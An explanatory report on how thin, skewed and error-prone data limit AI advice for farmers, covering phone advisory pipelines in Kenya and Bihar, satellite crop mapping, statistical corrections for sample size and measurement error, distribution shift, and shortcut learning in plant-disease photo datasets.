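# Thin, skewed and faulty data as limits on AI decision support in agriculture and similar sectors

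## Farm decisions, AI advice and thin data

Agricultural decision support is software that helps people make decisions about farming, such as when to plant, whether to spray and how much fertiliser to buy. It can also predict which districts will run short of food. Older tools used fixed calendars and rules written by agronomists. Most newer ones use machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from examples, such as thousands of leaf photographs, each labelled with the name of a disease. The quality of the advice depends heavily on those examples and on how closely they resemble the farm where the advice will be used.

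Much of the world's farmland has only thin data, meaning records that are too few, too unrepresentative or too poorly measured to train a model for a setting or to check one there. The problem mainly affects smallholders, who farm small plots, usually under two hectares. Most of the world's 570 million or more farms are that size, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026).

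### What the systems do

Farmers use photo diagnosis to help decide whether to treat a crop, and with what. The farmer photographs a leaf, often now in a chat app, and an image model returns the most likely disease or pest. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a Kenyan farmer who speaks to such an app in Kikuyu, photographs her maize leaves and learns that she has fall armyworm, a pest whose larvae devastate crops across Africa.

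Crop maps and yield forecasts are made from satellite images. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the world's farmland every few days, and anyone can download the images free. A model then assigns a crop to each pixel or estimates the yield in tonnes per hectare. The results are used mostly by ministries, insurance firms and relief agencies. Farmers benefit less, partly because of timing. The review *Sentinel-2 for Crop Yield Estimation* (2026) found that models are usually most accurate with images from late in the season, around grain-filling, when farmers have few decisions left to make.

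Advice on fertiliser and planting dates combines soil maps, weather forecasts and past trials. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes an app from the crop institute ICRISAT and Microsoft that recommends sowing windows and fertiliser rates for each village. More recent services tailor advice to individual plots. In Ethiopia, the research network CGIAR gave such fertiliser guidance to more than 50,000 smallholders who had previously had one standard recommendation.

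Chat and voice advisers use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to compose text itself, so a farmer can ask any question and follow up. The World Bank points out that earlier tools gave scripted replies, were designed for farmers who had smartphones and could read, and kept weather, pests and agronomy in separate apps. A voice adviser works on a basic phone.

Advice that gives the wrong pesticide concentration, fertiliser dose or planting date can cause a household to lose its harvest, and advice that is sound in Kenya's Great Rift Valley may be harmful on the plains of Bihar, in India.

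### One question from Embu County

Collis and colleagues report on five advisers that partner organisations built in Kenya and Bihar under the AIEP Initiative, a Gates Foundation programme. All five share roughly one design, and the paper follows an imagined call through it. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, is waiting for rain that has not come when it usually does. She rings the service and asks, in Swahili, when she should plant. Then:

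1. A speech-recognition model turns her recording into Swahili text.
2. A translation model turns the text into English, because the part that composes answers works mostly in English.
3. A classifier marks the question as one about beans that needs weather information, and the system requests a forecast from an outside provider.
4. The language model receives the question and the forecast, and the system finds matching passages in a collection of farming documents, here planting advice and calendars for beans in Kenya. This step is called retrieval: supplying a language model with passages from a chosen collection before it answers.
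5. The language model writes a reply from the forecast and the passages.
6. The translation model puts the reply into Swahili.
7. A speech-synthesis model reads it out, and she hears it between five and eight seconds after asking.

Each step uses the output of the one before, so if the first model misrecognises the spoken name of the crop, the later steps may produce a fluent answer about something else. The documents matter just as much. Most of the five teams assembled dozens of sources, some more than a hundred, largely manuals and guidelines from research institutes and government agencies. Checking them took a great deal of staff time. Retrieval makes it easier to see where an answer came from, but Collis and colleagues are clear that it does not prevent every error, because the system can fetch the wrong passage or the model can hallucinate, producing a claim its evidence does not support.

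No step in the chain uses a measurement from her field. The service works from her crop, beans, and her county, Embu, which runs from the slopes of Mount Kenya down to dry lowlands. The same week can be right for one farm in the county and too early for another.

A system like this involves three kinds of data, and each can be faulty independently of the others. *Training data* are the examples a model learns from. For the speech recogniser, these are recordings of Swahili speakers with the correct transcript of each. The answer attached to an example, such as the transcript, the crop in a field or the disease on a leaf, is its *label*. *Operational data* are what the system receives in use, here her recording and that day's forecast. *Reference data* are the labels or measurements that a tester treats as true when scoring a model, though they can be wrong.

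Reference data often come from judgements people make at a desk. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025), which presents a large model for mapping the earth from satellite images, includes a test of cropland mapping in eight African countries. The test uses 400 training points and 2,156 test points, an average of about 270 test points per country. Trained people judged which points were cropland from satellite images of each month of the growing season.

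### Why the records are thin

Farms produce data slowly. A plot gives one harvest figure a year, or two in places with two rainy seasons, so a decade of careful weighing yields ten or twenty numbers. Over 80% of Kenya's farmland depends on rain alone, according to the Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development's *National Agri-food Systems Investment Plan* (2026), so the growing conditions behind those numbers vary from year to year.

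According to the agriculture ministry's *Draft Kenya Agricultural Data, Information and Digital Policy* (2026), Kenya has never carried out a comprehensive census of agriculture, only a minor one in 2019. It therefore has no master sampling frame, the list from which a survey would draw a representative set of farms. Most official figures are administrative records from state corporations and extension officers, the public advisers who help farmers with agronomy, and the ministry says these records have many gaps. Scales and moisture meters are often in short supply, so officers may have to estimate yields or weigh grain without correcting for its moisture, which adds weight. Kenya does have a digital register of over 7.2 million farmers, which it uses for subsidies and livestock vaccination, but a list of farmers does not show how much their plots produced.

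Records from one crop or place are a poor substitute for records from another. Photographs of maize leaves do not teach a model cassava diseases, and a planting calendar for one valley may not suit the next. *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025) observes that many countries in sub-Saharan Africa remain chronically short of data although they are highly vulnerable to food crises, and warns that models from elsewhere may not carry over, because crops there are sparser and grow to a different timetable. (The general name for such a mismatch between training and use is distribution shift.)

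Satellite images can replace some field visits, but rain-fed crops grow in the rainy season, when cloud hides them. *Sentinel-2 for Crop Yield Estimation* lists cloud during critical growth periods among the main obstacles. The places with the worst coverage are in the tropics. *deFOREST* (2025), a study of tree loss, notes that Sentinel-2 gets fewer clear views of central Africa, most of the Amazon Basin and Southeast Asia than of the study's own test area. When fewer than 50 optical images were available in the monitoring period, the study found that a method using only optical images did significantly worse than one that also used radar, which passes through cloud.

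Small fields are the other difficulty. Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels are ten metres across. A square field of 0.16 hectares is forty metres on a side, so unless it lines up with the grid, only nine pixels fall wholly inside it, and up to sixteen more also cover part of a path, a hedge or a neighbour's crop. *Satellite-based Rabi rice paddy field mapping in India* (2025) reports results from Telangana state, where the average field was 0.16 hectares. Accuracy was 98.7% on fields of 0.8 to 4 hectares and 91.9% on those under 0.2, so the error rate rose about sixfold, from 1.3% to 8.1%. Where farmers grow two or three crops in one field, even the pixels wholly inside it contain a mixture.

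Satellite images also come without labels. For *A region-wide, multi-year set of crop field boundary labels for Africa* (2024), people outlined fields by hand on more than 32,000 images. Separating the smallest fields reliably takes pixels under two metres, but they used images with 4.8-metre pixels because no free source that sharp covers the continent season after season.

Chat advisers need text and speech, which are scarce in many languages. Collis and colleagues found that most good, current farming information exists only in English, and translating it does not help where it omits key crops or gives no practical advice for the region. Their teams managed English, Hindi and Swahili without much trouble but struggled with Gikuyu (Kikuyu) in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), about 19% of people speak English, yet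 it accounts for 45% of web addresses, 56% of the open datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and nearly 98% of scientific papers. Video is more evenly spread, with about 21% of YouTube in English, but this may help speech models more than it helps farmers who need written guidance.

Money follows the same map. By 2023, according to that report, venture capital had put a cumulative US$32 billion into the AI training-data industry:

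| Where the money went | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 56% |
| China | 17% |
| European Union | 15% |
| India | 3% |
| United Kingdom | 2% |
| Rest of the world | 6% |

The last row includes all of Africa and totals about US$2 billion. The measure is rough because it counts start-ups in any industry whose descriptions mention data management, collection or tracking, so the amount that reached farming is unknown. Still, the figure is consistent with the World Bank's report a year later that data quality and availability are the most common barriers to the use of AI in government.

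### Why people want the advice anyway

Human advisers are scarce too. India employs about 120,000 extension professionals, and the World Bank's 2026 report puts the ratio at about one for every 5,000 farmers. National guidelines ask for one to 400 in hilly areas, one to 750 on irrigated land and one to 1,100 on rain-fed land. The staff count and the World Bank ratio do not fit together, because 120,000 times 5,000 is 600 million, far more farmers than India has. The ratio presumably leaves out staff who do not work in the field. Collis and colleagues, citing a 2019 source, say only that the ratio is below one to 750, but either ratio would mean that farmers rarely see an adviser.

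Estimates for Kenya vary as well. The Star's *Invest in agriculture extension services for overall growth* (2024) gives one officer to 1,093 farm households, and The Standard's *Making agriculture 'cool' again* cites a report with one to 1,500. The ministry's *Kenya Agricultural Sector Extension Policy* (2023) set a target of one to 600 by 2029, and acknowledged that the ratio had not improved and that a significant share of the staff were close to retirement. Kenya has about 6.4 million farming households, so the target implies some 10,700 officers, against roughly 5,900 at The Star's ratio. Ratios also differ widely between counties. The Nation's *How a new agricultural extension policy could transform farming in Nakuru* gives one officer for about 1,143 farmers in Nakuru County. *Strengthening AEAS Delivery in Muranga County* (2024), a policy brief from AFAAS, an African network of advisory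 services, gives one for 7,950 in Murang'a County.

Phone services also cut the cost of advice, which the World Bank estimates can be US$30 to 35 per farmer a year in person and as little as US$0.15 by phone. Kenya's investment plan for 2026 to 2030 sets aside KES 111 billion, about US$860 million, for a programme of research, data and AI that includes a national agriculture data hub. However, much of the plan's overall budget is money the government hopes to raise from investors and lenders.

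The officers who advise farmers also gather much of the official data, so places with too few officers, where the case for an AI adviser is strongest, tend to have the least data to train it on or check it against.

### Scarcity, skew and measurement error

Thin data can have three defects. *Scarcity* means too few records. *Skew* means the records over-represent some farms, crops, places or seasons. *Measurement error* means a record differs from the truth, as when an officer guesses a yield by eye or a label names the wrong crop.

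*PLANTEUR* (2026), a carefully built test set for crop mapping in the tropics, has all three problems. Its labels come from the register in which French farmers declare what each parcel grows. It leaves out coffee and vanilla because there were far too few samples (scarcity). Only farmers in the European Union's farm-subsidy scheme have to declare their crops, so many small farms are missing (skew). Some labels may also not match what the images show, because a parcel's crop can change between seasons and the images do not match the growing season on Réunion, which is in the southern hemisphere (measurement error). The paper reports these limits, and the dataset is still of unusually high quality for the tropics.

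Thin, skewed and faulty data need different remedies. Suppose that maize yields average 1.5 tonnes a hectare in some district, but 2 tonnes on the fields near the road, where fertiliser is easier to get. An estimate from twenty fields chosen at random may be well off 1.5, and one from two hundred would usually come closer. A survey of ten thousand roadside fields will give a very precise estimate of 2 tonnes, which is too high for the district. Similarly, scales that read 10% heavy will be off by 10% however many sacks are weighed. More data of the same kind fixes scarcity but not skew or consistent measurement error, and the larger sample makes the result look more trustworthy.

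## How poor data lowers accuracy and why the loss stays hidden

Statisticians worked out long ago how much scarce data, measurement error and skew reduce accuracy, and most of the results need only arithmetic. The same arithmetic explains why an ordinary accuracy test can fail to detect the loss, and why it sometimes indicates a loss that hasn't occurred.

### A thousand fields worth forty-nine

Suppose an agency visits 1,000 maize fields, 50 in each of 20 villages, to train or check a model. Fields in the same village share soil, rain, a seed dealer and often a planting week, so the fiftieth field adds little information to the first 49. The usual measure of this similarity is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of total variation that lies between villages. It is zero when fields in the same village are no more alike than fields in different villages, and one when all fields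 in a village are identical.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish published a way to allow for this in 1965, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) extends it to the scoring of AI models. It leads to an effective sample size, the number of unrelated fields that would give the same precision:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of records and m is the number per village. With ρ at 0.4, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.4, or 20.6, so the 1,000 fields give about as much information as 49 unrelated ones. If a model gets 80% of the fields right and its mistakes cluster by village to that degree, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, compared with 2.5 for 1,000 unrelated fields.

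Going back to the same villages hardly helps. However many fields the team adds there, the effective number cannot pass 20 divided by 0.4, which is 50. The same 1,000 visits spread over 100 villages would be worth about 217, though the team would burn a lot more fuel. (The formula treats all the fields in a village as equally alike. On real land nearby places resemble each other more than distant ones, the pattern behind *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation* (2020), so spacing the visits out within a village would recover a little.)

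ρ is usually unknown in advance. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give a medical example in which 600 segments of brain-wave recording from 30 people carry about as much information as 48 independent segments. They advise treating the number of people as the sample size. By that rule, the agency's sample size is 20.

Small samples are sometimes enough. Burke, Driscoll and colleagues (2020), in *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development*, found that simple models relating a few measures of greenness to smallholder yields in Africa improved quickly up to about 30 to 50 good samples and then levelled off. A neural network with millions of parameters needs far more examples, or prior training on other data.

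### Errors in the inputs flatten the pattern

Random measurement error affects a model differently in its inputs than in its labels. Error in an input makes the model underestimate that input's effect. Suppose each extra 10 kg of nitrogen per hectare really adds 150 kg of maize, and a model learns this relationship from the doses farmers remember applying. Some farmers recorded as heavy users applied an ordinary amount, and their ordinary harvests lower the average for heavy users. Likewise, some farmers recorded as light users applied an ordinary amount, and their harvests raise the average for light users. The fitted slope is therefore the true slope multiplied by the reliability ratio, which is the variance of the true doses divided by the variance of the recorded ones. If half the recorded variation is error, the ratio is 0.5 and the model estimates that 10 kg of nitrogen adds only 75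 kg of maize. Software that weighs the price of fertiliser against that figure will advise many farmers to buy too little.

The slope a model learns shrinks quickly as input error grows. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) reports a loss of about 10% when the error is a third as large as the input's natural spread, and of half when the two are equal. Predictions also shift towards the average, so they are too high for the worst cases and too low for the best. This is a problem for relief agencies, which are mainly concerned with the worst cases. The effect is called attenuation, regression dilution or regression to the mean. *The Same Problem by Different Names* (2026) shows that these are the same thing, so a remedy from one discipline works in the others.

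The flattened slope is still the right one to use for predicting from records that are just as noisy. It misleads people who read it as the effect of fertiliser, or who later give the model more accurate measurements than it was trained on.

Weather data have the same problem. *Estimating the Impact of Weather on Agriculture* (2020) combined household surveys from six sub-Saharan African countries with several satellite-based weather products. The choice of product and weather measure substantially changed the estimates of farm productivity.

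### Errors in the labels spoil the score

Random error in the labels leaves the average slope alone. With enough examples the errors cancel, and a model can end up more accurate than the labels it learned from. The score suffers instead, because the tester is comparing good predictions with bad measurements. The usual score for a yield model is R², the share of the variation between fields that the model explains, and random label error caps it:

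measured R² = true R² × reliability of the labels

Reliability is again the share of the recorded variation that is real. If true yields in a district typically differ from the average by 1 tonne per hectare, and the reference measurements are typically wrong by the same amount, reliability is 0.5. A model with a true R² of 0.8 will then score 0.4 against those measurements. A perfect model will score 0.5, so a ministry that requires 0.6 will reject both. Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*, show that a ceiling of this kind applies to any regression model and depends only on the noise and the variance of the labels.

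A tester can estimate reliability by measuring the same thing twice. *Twice Is Nice* (2021) derives a corrected R² (here the squared correlation) by multiplying the model's correlations with two independent ground measurements, then dividing by the correlation between those measurements. On 557 sorghum fields in Mali, satellite estimates seemed nearly useless, with an R² of 0.07 against farmers' own reports and 0.20 against crop cuts, which are harvests from a small marked patch of each field. But the reports and crop cuts correlated at only 0.32 with each other, so the corrected R² is 0.37, which is still modest but almost twice the better of the two raw scores.

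Researchers could check the correction in Uganda because they had harvested some maize plots whole. The satellite estimates had an R² of 0.56 against those full harvests, and the corrected figure from small crop cuts was 0.52. That figure relied on a correlation between cuts that the team had assumed based on an earlier season's fieldwork. For irrigated wheat in Nepal, where two cuts from one field agreed closely (0.93), the correction made almost no difference.

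Burke and colleagues think the problem is widespread, and that published scores for satellite models probably understate how good the models are. In one test, they took wealth estimates for thousands of African villages and added increasing amounts of random error, retraining a model each time. The model's score fell steadily when tested against equally degraded data but hardly changed when tested against the original data. Three of the four authors co-founded a company that uses machine learning to measure economic outcomes, but the simulation's results match the formula. Burke and colleagues state that the result also depends on having plenty of training examples and largely random errors.

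Label errors can also change which model looks best. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that newer, more flexible image classifiers kept their lead over simpler ones when scored on the original, partly wrong labels. On corrected labels, that lead depended on how common the errors were.

Errors in reference data can greatly distort the measured accuracy of a yes-or-no classifier. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulates a classifier that gets 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative cases right, scored against reference data that are 90% right. If these rates applied to 1,000 fields, 100 of them diseased, the reference data would mark 90 diseased fields and 90 healthy fields as diseased. The classifier would flag 72 of the first group and 18 of the second. It would therefore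 appear to find 90 of 180 diseased fields, or 50%, when it actually finds 80%.

That holds if the classifier and the reference data make errors independently. If they are wrong on the same cases, the score can be too high, and Foody warns that independence is hard to assume when both rest on the same evidence. Labelling satellite images at a desk is one such case. If 20 of 100 cropland points are in small mixed plots that look like bush from above, and both the labeller and the model mark only those 20 as bush, the model gets a perfect score while missing a fifth of the cropland.

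Other errors, which statisticians call non-classical, depend on the true value or on something related to it. Suppose maize yields 1.5 tonnes per hectare on plots of every size, but owners of the smallest plots report 2 tonnes, perhaps because they round up a small harvest or misjudge a small area. A model trained on these reports will predict yields a third too high for the smallest plots, and testing it against held-out reports won't reveal the mistake because they contain the same error. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025), a study of survey answers on income, makes the general point that non-classical error in the outcome biases the model itself. Farm surveys contain both random and non-classical errors, so a test score may understate a model's accuracy where random error dominates and overstate it where non-classical error does.

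### Three kinds of shift

Skewed records can create a false pattern. In *How can we design better AI for agriculture using better data?*, an article for CGIAR, Koo recalls a phone survey in an East African country about farmers' use of new technologies. Reported use fell with distance from market, as expected, but rose sharply in the most remote areas. The rise appeared because generally only wealthier farmers there could afford phones, and they could afford the technologies too. The team had wondered whether remote farmers were simply more committed.

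Skew in a model's training data becomes distribution shift when someone uses the model elsewhere. The literature distinguishes three types of shift because they need different fixes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | What a given input means | More small fields than in the training data |
| Label shift | The mix of answers | What each answer looks like | Barley replaces wheat as the main crop |
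| Concept shift | What a given input means | Often the inputs themselves | Yellow leaves come from waterlogging, not nitrogen shortage |

The Telangana rice map is 98.7% accurate on larger fields and 91.9% accurate on the smallest, so covariate shift, here a change in the mix of field sizes, would affect its overall accuracy. It would score 98.0% on a test set with nine large fields for every small one. In a district with the opposite mix, the same model would score 92.6%, with nearly four times the error rate.

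Label shift matters most for disease alarms. If a test catches 95% of diseased plants and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones, 95% of its alarms are right in a test collection where half the photographs show disease. If 1,000 farmers each send a photograph and only 2% of the plants are diseased, the same test flags 19 of the 20 diseased plants and 49 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 19 of its 68 alarms, or about 28%, are right. The 2% figure suits routine scanning of whole fields better than an app that farmers open when a plant already looks ill, so the same product can deserve different levels of confidence depending on how it is used.

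Crop maps have the same problem. If a model is right on 95% of fields of the major crops and 40% of fields of the minor ones, its overall accuracy is 89.5% where minor crops make up 10% of fields, and 62% where they make up 60%.

Label shift can be corrected if the new crop mix is known. Kluger, Wang and Lobell (2021), in *Two Shifts for Crop Mapping*, describe a classifier trained where wheat is much more common than barley. It will label borderline fields as wheat, even in a region where barley is more likely. The correction multiplies the model's probability for each crop by that crop's share in the new region divided by its share in the training data, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. If wheat was 80% of the training fields and is 20% of the new ones, with barley making up the rest, then for a field that the model rates 60% wheat and 40% barley, the corrected probability of barley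 is 91%.

Kluger and colleagues combined this with a correction for regional differences in how crops look from space, such as those caused by a growing season that starts later. The combination cut misclassifications by an average of 22% over eleven training areas in southern France, and by 7%, 28% and 43% for three training areas in western Kenya. The method needs crop-area statistics for the new region. These are easier to find than labelled fields, but they come from official records, which have many gaps in Kenya.

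Concept shift is the worst of the three. Suppose a fifth of the maize plants in a district lack nitrogen, 90% of those plants have yellow leaves, and 10% of the others are yellow for some other reason. Of every 100 plants, 26 are yellow and 18 of those lack nitrogen, so an app that diagnoses nitrogen shortage from every yellow leaf is right 69% of the time. On a badly drained plain where waterlogging causes most of the yellowing, the same diagnosis from the same kind of photograph might be right 20% of the time, and applying urea would not fix the waterlogging. Burke and colleagues give a similar case from poverty mapping, where productive crops near a house could be a sign of wealth in one region and of relative poverty in another.

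According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this sort, because they fall outside anything the model has seen. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) similarly concludes that a model cannot be adapted afterwards without labelled examples from the new setting.

### Why nobody notices

The standard check on a model is a random split, which divides one dataset by chance into training and test examples. The test examples then come from the same villages, roads and faulty scales as the training examples. If the scales read 10% heavy, a model that predicts 10% too much scores very well. If the 1,000 fields sit in 20 villages, nearly every test field has dozens of neighbours in the training set, and the score shows only how well the model does in those villages. Repeating the split a hundred times gives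 a reassuringly steady score. Baygin and colleagues point out that a stable result can still measure the wrong thing, because however often the test is repeated, it covers only familiar subjects.

Average accuracy also hides poor results for minor crops. The 89.5% in the crop example is correct, but a reader cannot tell from it that growers of minor crops get the wrong answer more often than not. Scoring each crop separately would show this if the test set had enough examples of the minor crops, but the crops with the fewest test examples are usually also those with the fewest training examples.

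Developers cannot, in general, detect a loss of accuracy from unlabeled operational data alone, even though such data arrive in large quantities. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even with complete knowledge of the training setting and of the inputs in the new one, nobody can work out a model's accuracy in the new setting without assuming something about the kind of shift between the two.

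The yellow-leaf app shows why. In a new district, half the photographs show yellow leaves, up from 26%. If a yellow leaf is as likely as before to indicate nitrogen shortage (covariate shift), 69% of the app's nitrogen warnings are right. If nitrogen shortage has become more common but looks the same (label shift), half the plants must now be short of nitrogen, and 90% of the warnings are right. If waterlogging is the cause (concept shift), it is possible that almost none are right. The photographs are consistent with all three explanations.

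Garg and colleagues offer a practical method that predicts a model's accuracy from the share of new cases where its confidence exceeds a threshold. The predictions were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods on their image and text benchmarks, but Garg and colleagues say the method must fail for some shifts in the data. In crop mapping, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) found in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* that confidence stayed high even where image dates missed the local season and accuracy had collapsed.

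Automatic monitors that compare new inputs with old ones can also raise false alarms. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) notes that they react to any change, harmful or not. A new phone model with a different camera could set off a monitor that misses the waterlogged plain, where the yellow leaves look ordinary.

Outcomes can reveal bad advice, but in farming they arrive slowly. Research on monitoring models commonly notes that true answers often arrive late, in part or never, and *STUDD* (2021) presents a method for detecting changes in the data without them. A farmer who acts on a planting date in March learns the result at harvest, by which time hundreds of others have acted on the same advice. Even then, the harvest has many causes. If bad advice costs her a tenth of a 1.5-tonne harvest, she loses 150 kg, but rain, pests and seed can easily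 move the yield by 500 kg. She also has no second field where she ignored the advice, so she can't compare the two results.

Some errors even look like successes. In the earlier example of 1,000 farmers using the disease test, 50 get a wrong answer, 49 of them false alarms and one a missed infection. The 49 farmers with false alarms spray healthy plants, which stay healthy, so they have good reason to think the app saved the crop. Only the farmer with the missed infection is likely to find out, so a service that counted complaints would learn of only one of the 50 errors.

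### What the formulas leave open

Each formula needs a measured value, whether the reliability of the labels (ρ), the share of diseased plants or the local crop mix. Places with thin data seldom have these numbers, so theory can predict the likely direction of the error in a score but not its size. Random label error pushes a published score down, while an unrepresentative test set usually pushes it up. Both can affect the same dataset, so a score of 0.4 could be too low or too high.

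The effect of skew alone varies widely. *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in five European regions where farm registers record the crop on every declared parcel, so a model's true score could be calculated. The study imitated six ways field teams choose parcels in practice, drew 1,000 labels each time, and compared the score from a random split of those labels with the true score. Both were macro-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and count each class of crop equally, however rare. The figures below show how far the random split overstated the true score in three of the regions.

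| How the team chose parcels | Vaucluse, France | Goriška, Slovenia | Osnabrück, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.005 | −0.005 | 0.009 |
| Near roads | −0.001 | −0.006 | 0.007 |
| On low ground | 0.115 | 0.043 | 0.008 |
| In one pilot district | 0.171 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| Mostly large parcels | 0.132 | 0.198 | 0.031 |

Staying near roads when surveying, the habit that critics of field surveys mention most, did not lower accuracy here. Choosing large parcels lowered it by 0.2 in Goriška and by almost nothing in Osnabrück. A biased sample lowers accuracy only if the model does worse on the parcels the team skipped, and in Osnabrück it mostly did not.

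Holding out whole 5 km squares is a common precaution against testing on near neighbours of the training data, but in Goriška it still overstated accuracy by 0.18 because the held-out squares also contained mostly large parcels. Giving more weight to labels from under-sampled conditions reduced the worst error to about 0.07.

Zaytar and colleagues then applied the weighting to three Kenyan datasets for which the true score is unknown. Surveyors had collected one of them from the roadside with helmet-mounted cameras, and its estimate fell from 0.93 to 0.61. Every "not a crop" example in it was a point on the road itself, and the labels under-represented tree cover, which occupies 44% of the region. The 0.61 is uncertain, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.82, because the correction rests on the equivalent of 20 labels out of 2,478. The estimates for the other two datasets rose slightly, by amounts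 too small to distinguish from zero.

The team chose European regions where it expected large gaps, so 0.2 is probably near the top of the range for those practices there. The gaps could be larger in smallholder regions, because the European parcels are bigger than most smallholder fields and the simulations tested one poor survey practice at a time, while real surveys often combine several. Weighting can make a few labels from a neglected kind of field count for more, but it can't correct for a kind of field that nobody has visited.

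## Controlled experiments with plant disease photographs

Photographs of diseased leaves are useful for studying shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in one dataset but have nothing to do with the disease. A researcher can keep the list of diseases fixed, change only the photographs and measure how the score changes. Most of these experiments start from PlantVillage, a free 2015 collection of 54,305 photographs of single leaves from 14 crops, sorted into 38 classes such as tomato late blight or healthy apple. The collectors picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and photographed it outdoors with one digital camera, on sunny and cloudy days. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) cites a survey in which 67 of 160 studies used PlantVillage.

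In 2016 Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained neural networks on PlantVillage photographs. The networks classified about 99% of held-out photographs correctly, but 31% of pictures from other online sources. The researchers thought a larger and more varied collection would solve the problem. But more photographs of the same kind will not help if a model can reach the right answer on PlantVillage without using the symptoms.

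Five of the crops in the collection have only one class each, so a model can classify their leaves correctly just by recognising the plant. Every orange leaf has citrus greening, and every soybean leaf is healthy. These two crops make up about a fifth of the images, according to the counts in *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026). A model trained on the collection cannot identify an orange tree as healthy.

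### Eight pixels

Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, tested how well the photographs' labels could be predicted from pixels that show no disease. The experiment kept only eight pixels from each picture, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. These pixels make up less than 0.1% of the grey or black background and show no symptoms. Noyan then trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, with default settings on 80% of the reduced pictures and tested it on the other 20%.

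The random forest classified 49.0% of the test pictures correctly. Picking one of the 38 classes at random would give 2.6%. Always answering "citrus greening" is a stricter baseline and would be right about 10% of the time, so the model's accuracy was nearly five times as high.

Noyan repeated the procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds. The eight pixels gave 11.7% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The method does not produce high scores by itself, so the high scores on PlantVillage must come from the way people took the photographs.

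Noyan calls this capture bias, meaning that the camera, the light and the collectors' habits differ from class to class. Suppose the team photographed potato leaves with late blight on an overcast morning and healthy ones at noon on another day. The brightness of a corner pixel would then separate the two classes almost perfectly. A random split puts pictures from both days into both the training set and the test set, so a model that relied on brightness would still score well on the test.

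### Why cutting out the leaf does not settle it

The 2016 team tried the obvious remedy of deleting the background, and accuracy dropped by less than 1%. The networks evidently did not need the background, but that does not mean they relied on symptoms. The leaf and the grey sheet were photographed in the same light with the same camera, so a cut-out leaf still carries traces of when and where it was photographed.

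To test this, Noyan trained a random forest on a single number for each picture, its blurriness. It scored 11.7% with the whole picture, 10.0% with the cut-out leaf and 10.8% with the background. Noyan concludes that cutting out the leaf does not remove the bias. The argument about light is sound, but this evidence for it is weak, because a model that always answered "citrus greening" would score as well as the one trained on the leaf's blurriness.

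Molhi and colleagues ran a more direct test on 20,638 PlantVillage photographs of tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 classes. They trained a network in the usual way, then trained it further on a mixture of original pictures, leaves on black and leaves pasted onto blurred random noise. The second stage was meant to break the link between background and label. They scored the result on 3,109 test pictures in three versions:

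| Version of the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.97% |
| Leaf only | 96.62% |
| Background only | 23.58% |

Molhi and colleagues compare the last figure with the 6.7% expected from random guessing, but always guessing the largest class would score 15.5%, so the background adds perhaps eight points. Some of that gain may still come from the leaf, because the team separated leaf from background by colour. This method can leave the leaf's outline visible, and they say it may fail on badly discoloured leaves, so diseased tissue could have ended up in the "background" pictures. They also give no background-only score for the network before the second stage, so the reader cannot tell how much the remedy achieved, and they did not test it on field photographs.

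The 49.0% and 23.58% figures are compatible. Noyan measured how much information the background gives a model that sees nothing else, while Molhi and colleagues measured how much a model still used the background after training designed to discourage that. Neither experiment can show whether a high leaf-only score comes from symptoms or from lighting on the leaf. Telling these apart requires photographs from somewhere else.

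### The same diseases in other photographs

In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) repeated the 2016 test with newer networks and got much the same result. They trained three networks on PlantVillage alone and tested them on 252 pictures from PlantDoc, a collection with cluttered backgrounds, uneven light and partly hidden leaves. The best network's accuracy fell from 99.77% on PlantVillage to 28.57% on PlantDoc (95% interval 23.3% to 34.4%). The accuracy of the smallest, designed to run on a phone, fell from 98.88% to 13.10%.

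They also made heat maps of the parts of each picture that most influenced the answer. In every example they show, more than 80% of the influence lay outside the leaf, including for leaves that the network correctly called healthy. This fits the shortcut explanation, though a few chosen examples are not enough to establish how common the pattern is. The test set has only about nine pictures per class and each network was trained only once, so the ranking of the networks means little, but the collapse is far too large to be explained by either limitation.

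Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) also ran the test in reverse in *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*. They used the same network design and four classes (healthy, black rot, esca and leaf blight) throughout.

| Trained on | Tested on PlantVillage | Tested on vineyard photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | 99.84% | 16.67% |
| Vineyard photographs | 29.02% | 89.66% |

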